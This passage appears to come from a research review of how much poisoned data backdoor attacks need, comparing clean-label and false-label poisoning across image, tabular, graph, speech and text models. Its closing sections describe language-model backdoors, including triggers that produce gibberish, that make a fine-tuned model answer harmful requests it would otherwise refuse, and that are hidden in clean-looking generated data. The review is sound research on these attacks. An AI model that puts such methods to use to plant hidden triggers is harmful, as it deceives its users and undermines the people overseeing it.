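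Amplifying the trigger by 50% (γ = 1.5) also made a single poisoned image as effective as 20 without amplification. A comparison between one attack at γ = 1.5 and another at γ = 1 could therefore be off by a factor of 20 because of amplification alone.

The trade-off between trigger amplification and poison count was very different on IN-100. With 460 poisons, amplifying the trigger by 50% raised ASR to 74.18%, which is less than the attack achieved with 520 poisons and no amplification. The amplification therefore raised ASR by less than adding 60 poisons did, a 13% increase in poison count. We therefore can't use one conversion factor to correct published poison counts for γ. Training with a trigger strength of 16/255 instead of 12/255 also raised ASR by nine points on IN-100 when the test-time strength was 24/255.

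A trigger that is weaker at test time than in training lowers the attack success rate (ASR). In one experiment in *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reduced the test-time strength to 70% of the training strength, and ASR fell from 99.65% to 91.62%. They write that earlier studies generally assumed the two strengths should match. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) found that attacks with a fixed trigger are also vulnerable to changes in the trigger's appearance or position between training and testing. Tests that add triggers digitally avoid these changes, so they may underestimate how much poisoned data an attack needs when the trigger is a sticker or a pair of glasses seen through a camera.

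### The victim's network

Yang and colleagues trained six kinds of network from scratch on CIFAR-10 with the checkerboard trigger. Four were convolutional and two, CCT and ViT-Small, were transformer-based.

| Network | m | ASR, γ = 1 | ASR, γ = 1.5 | ASR, γ = 2 | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 20 | 98.83% | 99.90% | 99.99% | 95.53% |
| ResNet-18 | 20 | 95.72% | 99.76% | 99.99% | 94.55% |
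| VGG16 | 20 | 92.13% | 99.40% | 99.94% | 93.06% |
| MobileNetV3 | 20 | 89.09% | 97.64% | 98.76% | 92.67% |
| CCT | 20 | 50.23% | 75.23% | 89.26% | 88.35% |
| CCT | 100 | 76.06% | 98.37% | 99.89% | 88.38% |
| ViT-Small | 20 | 35.77% | 58.73% | 79.63% | 83.81% |
| ViT-Small | 100 | 53.58% | 84.18% | 94.58% | 83.72% |

The two transformers needed many more poisoned images, and even five times as many left both well below 90% unless the attacker amplified the trigger. Amplifying the trigger by half helped about as much on these networks as using five times as many poisoned images. This effect is large, though smaller than for a ResNet-18.

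ASR follows clean accuracy closely in this table, and Yang and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 is too small for transformers to learn either the ordinary task or the trigger well. Their tests on pretrained networks support this. They fine-tuned three ImageNet-trained networks on IN-100 with 520 poisoned images. ASR was 79.21% for Swin-T, a transformer, and 82.13% and 84.51% for two convolutional networks.

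Nguyen and colleagues found a larger difference even when the transformer was accurate. They poisoned 500 randomly chosen airplanes with three ordinary triggers:

| Trigger | ResNet-18 | VGG19 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 45.01% | 78.39% | 11.26% |
| Blended picture | 37.55% | 23.84% | 23.10% |
| Wave | 60.54% | 45.54% | 35.55% |

The ViT classified nearly 99% of clean images correctly, so a failure to learn the ordinary task can't explain its low attack success rates. Its resistance to these triggers may have more to do with what it learned before training on the poisoned data. If it could already recognise airplanes, correctly labelled poisoned images of them would do little to make it associate the trigger with that class.

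The best trigger also changes with the network. The wave did best on the ResNet-18 and the patch on the VGG19. The patch reached an ASR of 63.24% with 250 images on the VGG19, but by interpolation would need about 770 to do so on the ResNet-18. The wave needed about 840 images on the VGG19 to match what 500 achieved on the ResNet-18. Ranking the attacks' efficiency on only one network could therefore give the wrong ranking for another.

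Attacks that use a surrogate depend on the network in another way. Researchers often give the surrogate the same architecture as the victim, which a real attacker may not know. A mismatch weakens some attacks more than others. Zeng and colleagues tested Narcissus with nine combinations of three networks. ASR stayed between 82.05% and 100%, and a matching surrogate wasn't always the best. *Sleeper Agent* lost more than half of its ASR when its designers changed the victim's architecture.

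### The target class and the size of the dataset

For the checkerboard trigger, the choice of target class makes little difference. The best and worst classes differed by about six points of ASR on CIFAR-10 and eight on IN-100. The class Yang and colleagues used in their main CIFAR-10 tests was one of the easier ones, but only about three points above the average. The pattern doesn't depend on the target class, so we might expect its ASR to vary less across classes than that of triggers or poisons computed from the target class.

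The wave on German traffic signs gave a much less regular picture. Nguyen and colleagues poisoned 10% of the target class for four classes of different sizes:

| Images in the target class | m | ASR, random images | ASR, unusual images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 150 | 48.07% | 57.12% |
| 900 | 90 | 43.87% | 44.70% |
| 300 | 30 | 1.66% | 24.36% |
| 150 | 15 | 16.30% | 27.75% |

The target-class rate was the same throughout, but ASR varied by more than 45 points for random images. The poison count explains much of this, since the two larger classes received three to ten times as many poisons as the two smaller ones. It doesn't explain why 15 poisons did better than 30. Some property of the signs must matter too, or the results vary a lot between runs.

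Schwarzschild and colleagues held the global poison rate at 1% and changed the size of the dataset, which they drew from CIFAR-10:

| Training images | m | Turner and colleagues | Saha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 6% | 26% |
| 5,000 | 50 | 10% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 4% | 55% |
| 20,000 | 200 | 4% | 56% |
| 30,000 | 300 | 30% | 59% |
| 40,000 | 400 | 68% | 62% |
| 50,000 | 500 | 92% | 53% |

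As the dataset grew at a fixed poison rate, the attack by Turner and colleagues went from almost useless to highly effective, while the other attack with a trigger barely changed after the first few steps. Which of the two looks better depends on the dataset's size. The success rate of one attack without a trigger fell from 100% with five poisons to 26% with 500. The poison count and the dataset size changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The results still show why the paper rejects the poison rate as a measure of an attacker's budget.

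The full-size test of the attack by Turner and colleagues gave a result of 92%, compared with the 86% reported earlier for the same count and dataset. This experiment used only about 50 trials for that attack, so the six-point difference could be due to chance, and differences of this size between papers may not be meaningful.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also argue that success depends strongly on the pair of classes. They tested this only for the two attacks without triggers, by comparing the pair used in the original paper with random pairs. One attack succeeded 80% of the time with the original pair and 92% with random pairs. The other succeeded 83% and 88% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. The original pair was harder in both cases, so the choice of pair didn't inflate the results in these papers.

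The same researchers estimated how much of a class one attacker might control. They searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 class names and counted how many of the first 100 results came from the same source. The largest source supplied between 5 images, for frogs, and 14, for dogs, so an attacker who controlled it could poison at most 5% to 14% of the images collected for a class. The best CIFAR-10 attacks use 20 or 25 images, or 0.4% to 0.5% of the class, which is well within this limit. An attack that uses 500 images, or 10% of the class, would be within the limit for only some classes. The checkerboard attack on IN-100 needs 40% of the target class, which is above the limit for every class searched.

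### Testing the trigger on an unpoisoned model

A high ASR shows that the trigger works on the poisoned model, but the poisons may not be the reason. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) distinguishes backdoor attacks from evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters the input to fool an unpoisoned model. An optimized trigger can work partly through the backdoor and partly as an evasion attack. To find out how much the poisons contribute, researchers have to test the same triggered images on a model trained on clean data.

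Write a₀ for the ASR on the unpoisoned model and a for the ASR on the poisoned one. The net contribution of the poisons is a − a₀. As a share of the images that the trigger didn't already redirect, it is

(a − a₀) / (1 − a₀).

The ASR on poisoned models can be misleading on its own, since it makes the two versions of Huynh and colleagues' noise trigger look about equally good. For the version that also works on clean models, 2,500 poisons raised ASR by only 3.4 points, or 39% of the possible increase. For the version with a penalty against this, the same number of poisons raised ASR by 91 points, or 98% of the possible increase.

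This problem affects the budget ratio even more. If a trigger already has an ASR above 90% on a clean model, it needs zero poisons to reach 90%, so the ratio is zero and the clean-label attack wins without planting a backdoor.

For unpoisoned models tested with the checkerboard trigger on CIFAR-10, a₀ was 5.20%, and it was 5.18% when Yang and colleagues amplified the trigger by half. On the other three datasets it was below 0.1%. Even the single-poison result of 74.41% therefore comes almost entirely from poisoning. Yang and colleagues tested the unpoisoned models only with their own checkerboard trigger, not with the noise used by the attacks they compared it with.

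The ASR on a clean model will rarely be zero, because the model makes mistakes. If it has K classes and an error rate of e, we would expect it to classify about e/(K − 1) of the images from other classes as the target class without any trigger. For the clean CIFAR-10 model of Yang and colleagues, this is 5.86%/9 = 0.65%. With the checkerboard, the ASR was eight times as high, so the pattern pushes a clean model slightly towards "airplane".

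The same calculation raises a doubt about Narcissus, because Zeng and colleagues don't say which trigger they tested on their unpoisoned models.

| Dataset | Clean model's error rate | Expected from ordinary mistakes | Reported ASR on the clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.41% | 0.49% | 0.44% |
| PubFig | 6.36% | 0.08% | 0.00% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 35.18% | 0.18% | 0.13% |

All three figures are about what we would expect with no trigger. They may be correct for Narcissus, but it would be a little surprising if noise designed to resemble a bird, at a strength of 48/255, didn't make a clean model answer "bird" more often than usual. The re-run by Yang and colleagues offers some indirect reassurance. At 10/255, Narcissus noise had no effect even on a model with 20 poisons, so it presumably doesn't fool clean models at that strength, but the amplified trigger remains untested.

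A proper check tests a clean model with the trigger at its full test-time strength, since amplifying the trigger may also make it better at fooling clean models. The clean model should have the victim's architecture and target class. It should also differ from the attacker's surrogate, because noise optimized against one model will usually fool that model more often than others. Every attack in a comparison needs its own check.

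### What a fair comparison has to fix

To measure the budget ratio of clean-label to dirty-label poisons, researchers should run both attacks on the same dataset, target classes and victim networks, with the same augmentation, optimizer and number of epochs. They should test several poison counts and train several models at each, with a new random choice of images every time. The table lists the most common ways published comparisons depart from this and the error each is likely to cause in the ratio.

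| Departure from equal conditions | Likely error in the budget ratio |
|---|---|
| Only the clean-label attacker amplifies the trigger at test time | Too low |
| The clean-label trigger must stay within ε, but the dirty-label patch may replace pixels completely | Too high |
| The clean-label trigger also fools unpoisoned models | Too low |
| Only the clean-label attacker has a surrogate with the victim's architecture | Too low |
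| The clean-label attack is one-to-one and the dirty-label attack all-to-one | Too low |
| The clean-label trigger is optimized and the dirty-label trigger is a plain patch | Too low |
| The target class is so small that the clean-label attacker runs out of images | Too high, or no ratio at all |
| Researchers tune the clean-label attack themselves and run the dirty-label attack at default settings | Too low |

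Most of these errors make clean-label attacks seem to need less poisoned data than they do, partly because the comparisons usually come from papers that propose a new clean-label attack. Researchers have more reason to find the best settings for their own attack than for its competitors. The limit on ε puts the clean-label attacker at a disadvantage, but amplification can offset much of that disadvantage, as it did for the checkerboard on CIFAR-10.

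Augmentation and the choice of network can raise or lower the ratio of clean-label to dirty-label poisons, depending on the trigger. Flips and crops ruin a single faint patch in one corner but do little harm to a pattern that covers the whole image. Leaving them out therefore favours the attack that uses the corner patch, which in most comparisons is the dirty-label one, and would make the ratio too high. Yet Zeng and colleagues, who used augmentation, needed only about a hundredth as many poisons for the dirty-label patch as *BackdoorBench*, which didn't. Either other differences between the two setups outweighed augmentation, or augmentation affects a fully visible patch quite differently from a faint one.

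## Evidence from tables, graphs, speech and text

Correct labels also make backdoor attacks harder on other kinds of data, but how much harder varies widely. On some tables of numbers they may make no difference, while in one set of speech experiments the attack with correct labels failed with every amount of poisoned data tested. Few of these studies tested enough different amounts to give a precise ratio between the poisoned data needed with correct labels and with false labels.

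### Tables

A row of tabular data is a list of separate values, such as a loan applicant's income and debts. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* compares false and correct labels using a single feature value as the trigger. This value exceeds the feature's highest value in the clean data by 10% of the feature's range. The clean-label attacker inserts it into rows of the target class and changes nothing else.

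The most detailed comparison uses CovType, a dataset on types of forest cover, and a network called TabNet. A successful attack took 37 poisoned rows with false labels and about 121 with correct ones, a ratio of 3.3. The paper gives these budgets as 0.01% and nearly 2%, which looks like a 200-fold difference. But 0.01% is a share of the roughly 370,000 training rows, while 2% is a share of the 6,075 rows in the target class. As a share of all training rows, the clean-label budget is 0.033%. (A figure of about 60 rows also appears in the paper, but it only converts 1% of the target class into a count. It isn't the dirty-label budget, so the ratio of two given earlier for this experiment is too low.)

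On two other datasets, HIGGS and LOAN, the clean-label attack needed twice the poisoning rate of the dirty-label attack. The paper doesn't specify what these rates are percentages of. If both are percentages of the whole training set, the clean-label attack needed twice as many poisoned examples. But both datasets have two classes, so if the clean-label rate is again a percentage of the target class, and that class is about half of the data, the two attacks needed about the same number.

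These ratios are far smaller than the roughly 140 for a plain patch on CIFAR-10, even though nobody optimized the trigger. Much of the difference is probably due to the out-of-range value, which appears in no clean row and so makes poisoned rows easy to distinguish. The choice of feature mattered more than the label did, since moving the trigger to a different feature could change the required poisoning rate by a factor of 20 or more.

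The clean-label attack had a low ASR against a larger network, SAINT, on the datasets with more than two classes, although single-value triggers with false labels also performed poorly there. The researchers also tried a less conspicuous trigger, which sets three features to their most common values. On HIGGS, this trigger made even a clean model predict the target class in most cases, so a high ASR with it is weak evidence of a backdoor.

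### Graphs

In node classification, a model sorts the nodes of a network, such as scientific papers linked by citations, into classes. Xing, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A clean-label graph backdoor attack method in node classification task*, took the largest feature values of a well-connected node in the target class and copied them into other nodes of that class. They then compared this with a dirty-label attack at the same poisoning rate of 4%. Averaged over all target classes, the ASRs for a network called ChebNet were:

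| Dataset | Correct labels | False labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 88% | 97% |
| CiteSeer | 99% | 99% |
| PubMed | 89% | 93% |
| Flickr | 98% | 99% |

Some individual results show a much larger gap between correct and false labels than the averages do. For one class of Cora, a different network gave an ASR of 47.6% with correct labels and 98.5% with false ones.

We can't turn these results into a budget ratio, because both attacks are reported at only one rate and it isn't clear what the 4% is a share of. Cora has 140 labelled training nodes, 20 in each class, so 4% would be five or six nodes if it is a share of the training set but less than one if it is a share of the class. On Flickr, the training-set reading is the problem, because 4% of the training set is 1,785 nodes and the smallest class has only 1,742.

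The trigger also consists of features typical of the target class, so it may push an unpoisoned model towards that class. The comparison doesn't include an unpoisoned model.

### Speech

The gap is much wider for sound. *A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Attacks in Various Domains* (Koffas, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) tested backdoors on images, text, speech and graphs, with both false and correct labels for everything except graphs. The speech data were one-second recordings of single words, and the trigger was a high-pitched tone lasting 20 to 80 milliseconds.

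When a convolutional network was trained to recognise ten words, 100 falsely labelled recordings gave an almost perfect attack success rate. The clean-label attack still failed with 200, the largest number tested, so it needs more than twice as many recordings and possibly far more. With 30 words, even 547 correctly labelled recordings weren't enough. That is more than 40% of an average class, so the attacker has little room to add more.

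A more elaborate clean-label attack did succeed on speech. In *Clean Label Attacks Against SLU Systems*, Li Xinyuan, Joshi and colleagues (2024) attacked a model that extracts the meaning of spoken commands. The trigger, a short car horn, is meant to make the model interpret "activate" as "deactivate". They applied the adversarial method of Turner and colleagues to sound, altering recordings of "deactivate" commands so that a surrogate model tended to classify them as "activate".

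They chose the recordings either at random or by the surrogate's loss, preferring the ones it found hardest.

| Share of eligible recordings poisoned | False labels | Correct labels, random choice | Correct labels, hard samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81.7% | 1.8% | – |
| 2% | 99.5% | 0.8% | – |
| 5% | 94.7% | 21.0% | 79.5% |
| 10% | 99.7% | 97.0% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 97.6% | 94.3% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 98.7% | 100% | 100% |

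The paper's abstract describes the 10% as a share of the training data, but in the experiments it is a share of only the eligible recordings. The eligible recordings are the "deactivate" commands for the clean-label attack and the "activate" commands for the dirty-label attack.

By linear interpolation, a 90% ASR requires poisoning about 1.5% of the eligible recordings when the labels are false and 9.5% when they are correct. If the two commands have similar numbers of recordings, the ratio of clean-label to false-label poisoned recordings is a little over 6. Choosing hard samples lowers the clean-label share to about 7.6% and the ratio to about 5. Only the clean-label attacker has a surrogate model, which shares the victim's architecture, so the ratio would probably be higher for an attacker who doesn't know the victim's network.

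Chance has a large effect on these numbers. In one run, poisoning hard samples equal to 1.5% of the eligible recordings gave an ASR of 99.3%, a main result in the abstract. When Li Xinyuan and colleagues repeated that attack with ten different random seeds, ASR averaged 71.7% with a standard deviation of 28.3 points. Choosing hard samples could therefore reduce the amount of poisoned data needed by more or less than the table indicates, but the attacker can't count on success at 1.5%.

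A louder horn at test time helped much only if the horn in training was loud enough for the model to learn. With 10% of the recordings poisoned and a moderately loud horn in training, making the horn about three times stronger at test time raised the attack success rate from 90.5% to 99.5%. With a much quieter horn in training, a tenfold increase at test time raised the rate only from 3.8% to 5.9%.

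### Text classification

Koffas and colleagues also inserted a trigger of one to four words into two sets of texts. The clean-label attack worked on IMDB, a set of film reviews that a model sorts into positive and negative, where they used between 50 and 200 poisons out of 20,000 training reviews. It needed more poisons on AG News, a set of short news articles on four topics, especially when the network started with word representations learned from a much larger collection of text.

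They attribute this to the same competition between trigger and content that makes attacks with correct labels harder on images. Most words in a news article are closely tied to its topic, so the model can classify the article without the trigger. A film review is longer, and only a few of its words show whether the reviewer liked the film. The same study found a similar contrast between two image datasets. With 300 falsely labelled images, ASR was 100% on both CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing. But on Fashion-MNIST the clean-label attack remained weak even with 850 images, perhaps because the network easily learns to recognise each kind of clothing.

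If texts that are easy to classify make poor poisons, texts that are hard to classify should make better ones. In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, Kirci and Gursoy (2025) trained a surrogate model on the whole training set, then poisoned the target-class texts that it rated least likely to belong to that class. They tested four triggers: an inserted sentence, inserted nonsense words, a Biblical writing style and a fixed sentence structure. They poisoned 2% of the whole training set, or between 138 and 450 texts depending on the dataset.

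Across 48 combinations of trigger, dataset and network, the average attack success rate (ASR) rose from 42.2% with random texts to 67.7% with hard ones. Some increases were much larger than the average. With nonsense words as the trigger in IMDB reviews, ASR against BERT, a widely used language model, rose from 6.5% to 93.9%.

The average gain is somewhat inflated, because training seems to have failed in some of the random-choice runs. In six of them, ASR was exactly zero and clean accuracy was either 49.9% on a two-class task or 86.0%, a value that recurs across different triggers and networks. Those models probably learned to give every text the same label. Without these six combinations, ASR averages 48.2% with randomly chosen texts and 67.7% with hard ones, so the gain is about 20 points instead of 25.

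Nearly all of that gain comes from the three networks that were trained on large amounts of text before the attack. Choosing hard texts raised their average ASR from 44% to 70%, again leaving out the six failed runs. For the fourth network, an LSTM trained from scratch, average ASR rose only from 58% to 61%. This fits the theory that a model which already recognises the target class learns little from easy, correctly labelled poisons. The surrogate was a BERT model, so the texts selected with it may also have worked better on similar networks. But in the one attack where Kirci and Gursoy used an LSTM as the surrogate for an LSTM victim, the result on IMDB was no better, at 15.7% compared with 16.0%.

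The experiments didn't include attacks with false labels, so the results show how much a clean-label attacker can gain from selection but not how much of the gap between clean-label and false-label attacks remains. The attacker also needs texts from every class to train the surrogate model.

*CleanBattack* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack for someone who knows only the training texts of the target class. The attack builds its trigger from specially designed vectors and inserts it by replacing words with synonyms. The paper reports attack success rates 6.3% and 15.9% higher than the baselines. These gains don't give a ratio between the amounts of poisoned data needed with correct and false labels.

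According to *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026), clean-label attacks on text are challenging mainly because the attacker must insert a trigger that suits the original text without distorting its meaning. If a changed word turns a positive review into a negative one, the unchanged label is no longer correct, a problem that a faint pattern on a photograph doesn't cause.

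### What a correct label means when the output is free text

Instruction tuning trains chatbots and similar models on pairs of prompts and responses. When the response is a class name, attacks can still be divided into dirty-label and clean-label. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025), for example, a dirty-label attacker inserts trigger phrases into 3% of the examples and changes their answers to the target class.

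Open-ended responses are harder to sort into correct and false labels, because a prompt can have many acceptable answers. *The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) distinguishes clean-label poisoning, which leaves the original output unchanged, from what it calls benign-label poisoning, which substitutes a different but harmless output. For example, if an attacker adds a trigger to a training question asking for the capital of France, keeping the answer "Paris" is clean-label poisoning, and changing it to "Happy to help" is benign-label poisoning. Changing it to "Lyon" is equivalent to using a false label.

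Tan and colleagues trained models on prompts that contained a trigger and were paired with a harmless one-word reply, and found that the attack's success levelled off at around 50 poisoned examples. They contrast this with clean-label attacks, which often need higher poisoning rates than dirty-label ones. But the attacker in their experiment wrote the replies, which someone limited to correct labels in the usual sense couldn't do, so the result isn't evidence that clean-label attacks now need as little poisoned data as dirty-label ones.

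An attacker who can't change any responses can only add the trigger to examples whose responses already show the desired behaviour. For instance, to make a model answer in German when it sees the trigger, the attacker could add the trigger to prompts that already have German answers. The number of such examples limits the attack, just as the size of the target class does for images. If no correct response shows the behaviour, as with producing gibberish, this kind of attack is impossible.

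Correct answers can also carry the attacker's influence. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model to respond only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for prompts containing the name "Michael". They kept only properly formatted lists of integers, so the training examples contained no German. They mixed 5,000 of these lists with 100,000 that the same model wrote for other users without the instruction. A copy of the original model trained on this mixture answered 72.0% of ordinary questions in German when the prompt mentioned Michael, and none when it didn't.

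Anyone checking those 5,000 responses would find nothing wrong with them, because they do what the user asked. They aren't untouched, though, because the attacker chose the model that wrote them. The amount of poisoned data that a "clean-label" attack on generated text needs therefore depends on whether the term means that the responses look correct or that the attacker hasn't changed them.

Papers on generative models still describe clean-label attacks as weaker than attacks with false labels. *HalluProbe* (2026), which covers models that describe images, does so without giving the amounts of poisoned data.

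### Poison counts in language models

The best-known evidence on how much poisoned data it takes to backdoor a language model comes from the October 2025 study *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Its main attack makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contains a piece of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred randomly chosen tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, and repeated each setting with three random seeds.

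The attack succeeded with 250 documents at every size and failed with 100, so the required number stayed between 100 and 250 while the amount of training text grew about 22-fold. That number could still have risen by a factor of up to 2.5 without showing up in the experiment, so "near-constant" is a better description than "constant".

The percentages in this study are shares of tokens, not of documents, and the 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens. If the documents were much shorter, 250 of them would make up a smaller percentage, and the experiment doesn't show whether they would be enough.

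Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on ASR at a given number of poisons, and the same was true for GPT-3.5-turbo. However, when many poisons fell into the same training batch, the attack needed more of them to succeed, possibly because the model learned from them in fewer separate steps.

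None of these experiments compares false labels with correct ones. Pretraining text has no labels, but a document that turns into gibberish after the trigger resembles a falsely labelled example, because nothing in the ordinary text supports that continuation. The poisoned fine-tuning examples resemble false labels even more closely, since they pair a harmful request with an answer the model should have refused to give. The study is therefore evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their percentage when the attacker controls the output, but it leaves open whether the same holds for correct responses.

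Clarke and colleagues have since shown that the number of poisoned examples isn't always enough to predict success either. When they trained a model on only the 5,000 poisoned number lists, it never answered in German. With 20 times as many poisoned lists and still no clean ones, it did so at most 4.0% of the time. Adding clean lists made the attack stronger, even though it lowered the poisoned share of the data. However many clean examples they added, though, the attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned ones.

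Their explanation is that the training data must contrast examples with and without the trigger. If every list comes with the name Michael, the data doesn't show whether the German influence goes with the name or with the task. The fine-tuning experiments on refusals had this contrast from the start, because they included one refused harmful request without the trigger for every poisoned one.

The same thing happened with false labels in a small image classifier. Clarke and colleagues added a white patch to 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, labelled them all "7", and trained the classifier on these together with ordinary examples of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they put the patch on test images of those last four digits, the classifier called 9.8% of them a 7. Keeping the same 500 poisoned images but adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch raised this to 60.5%.
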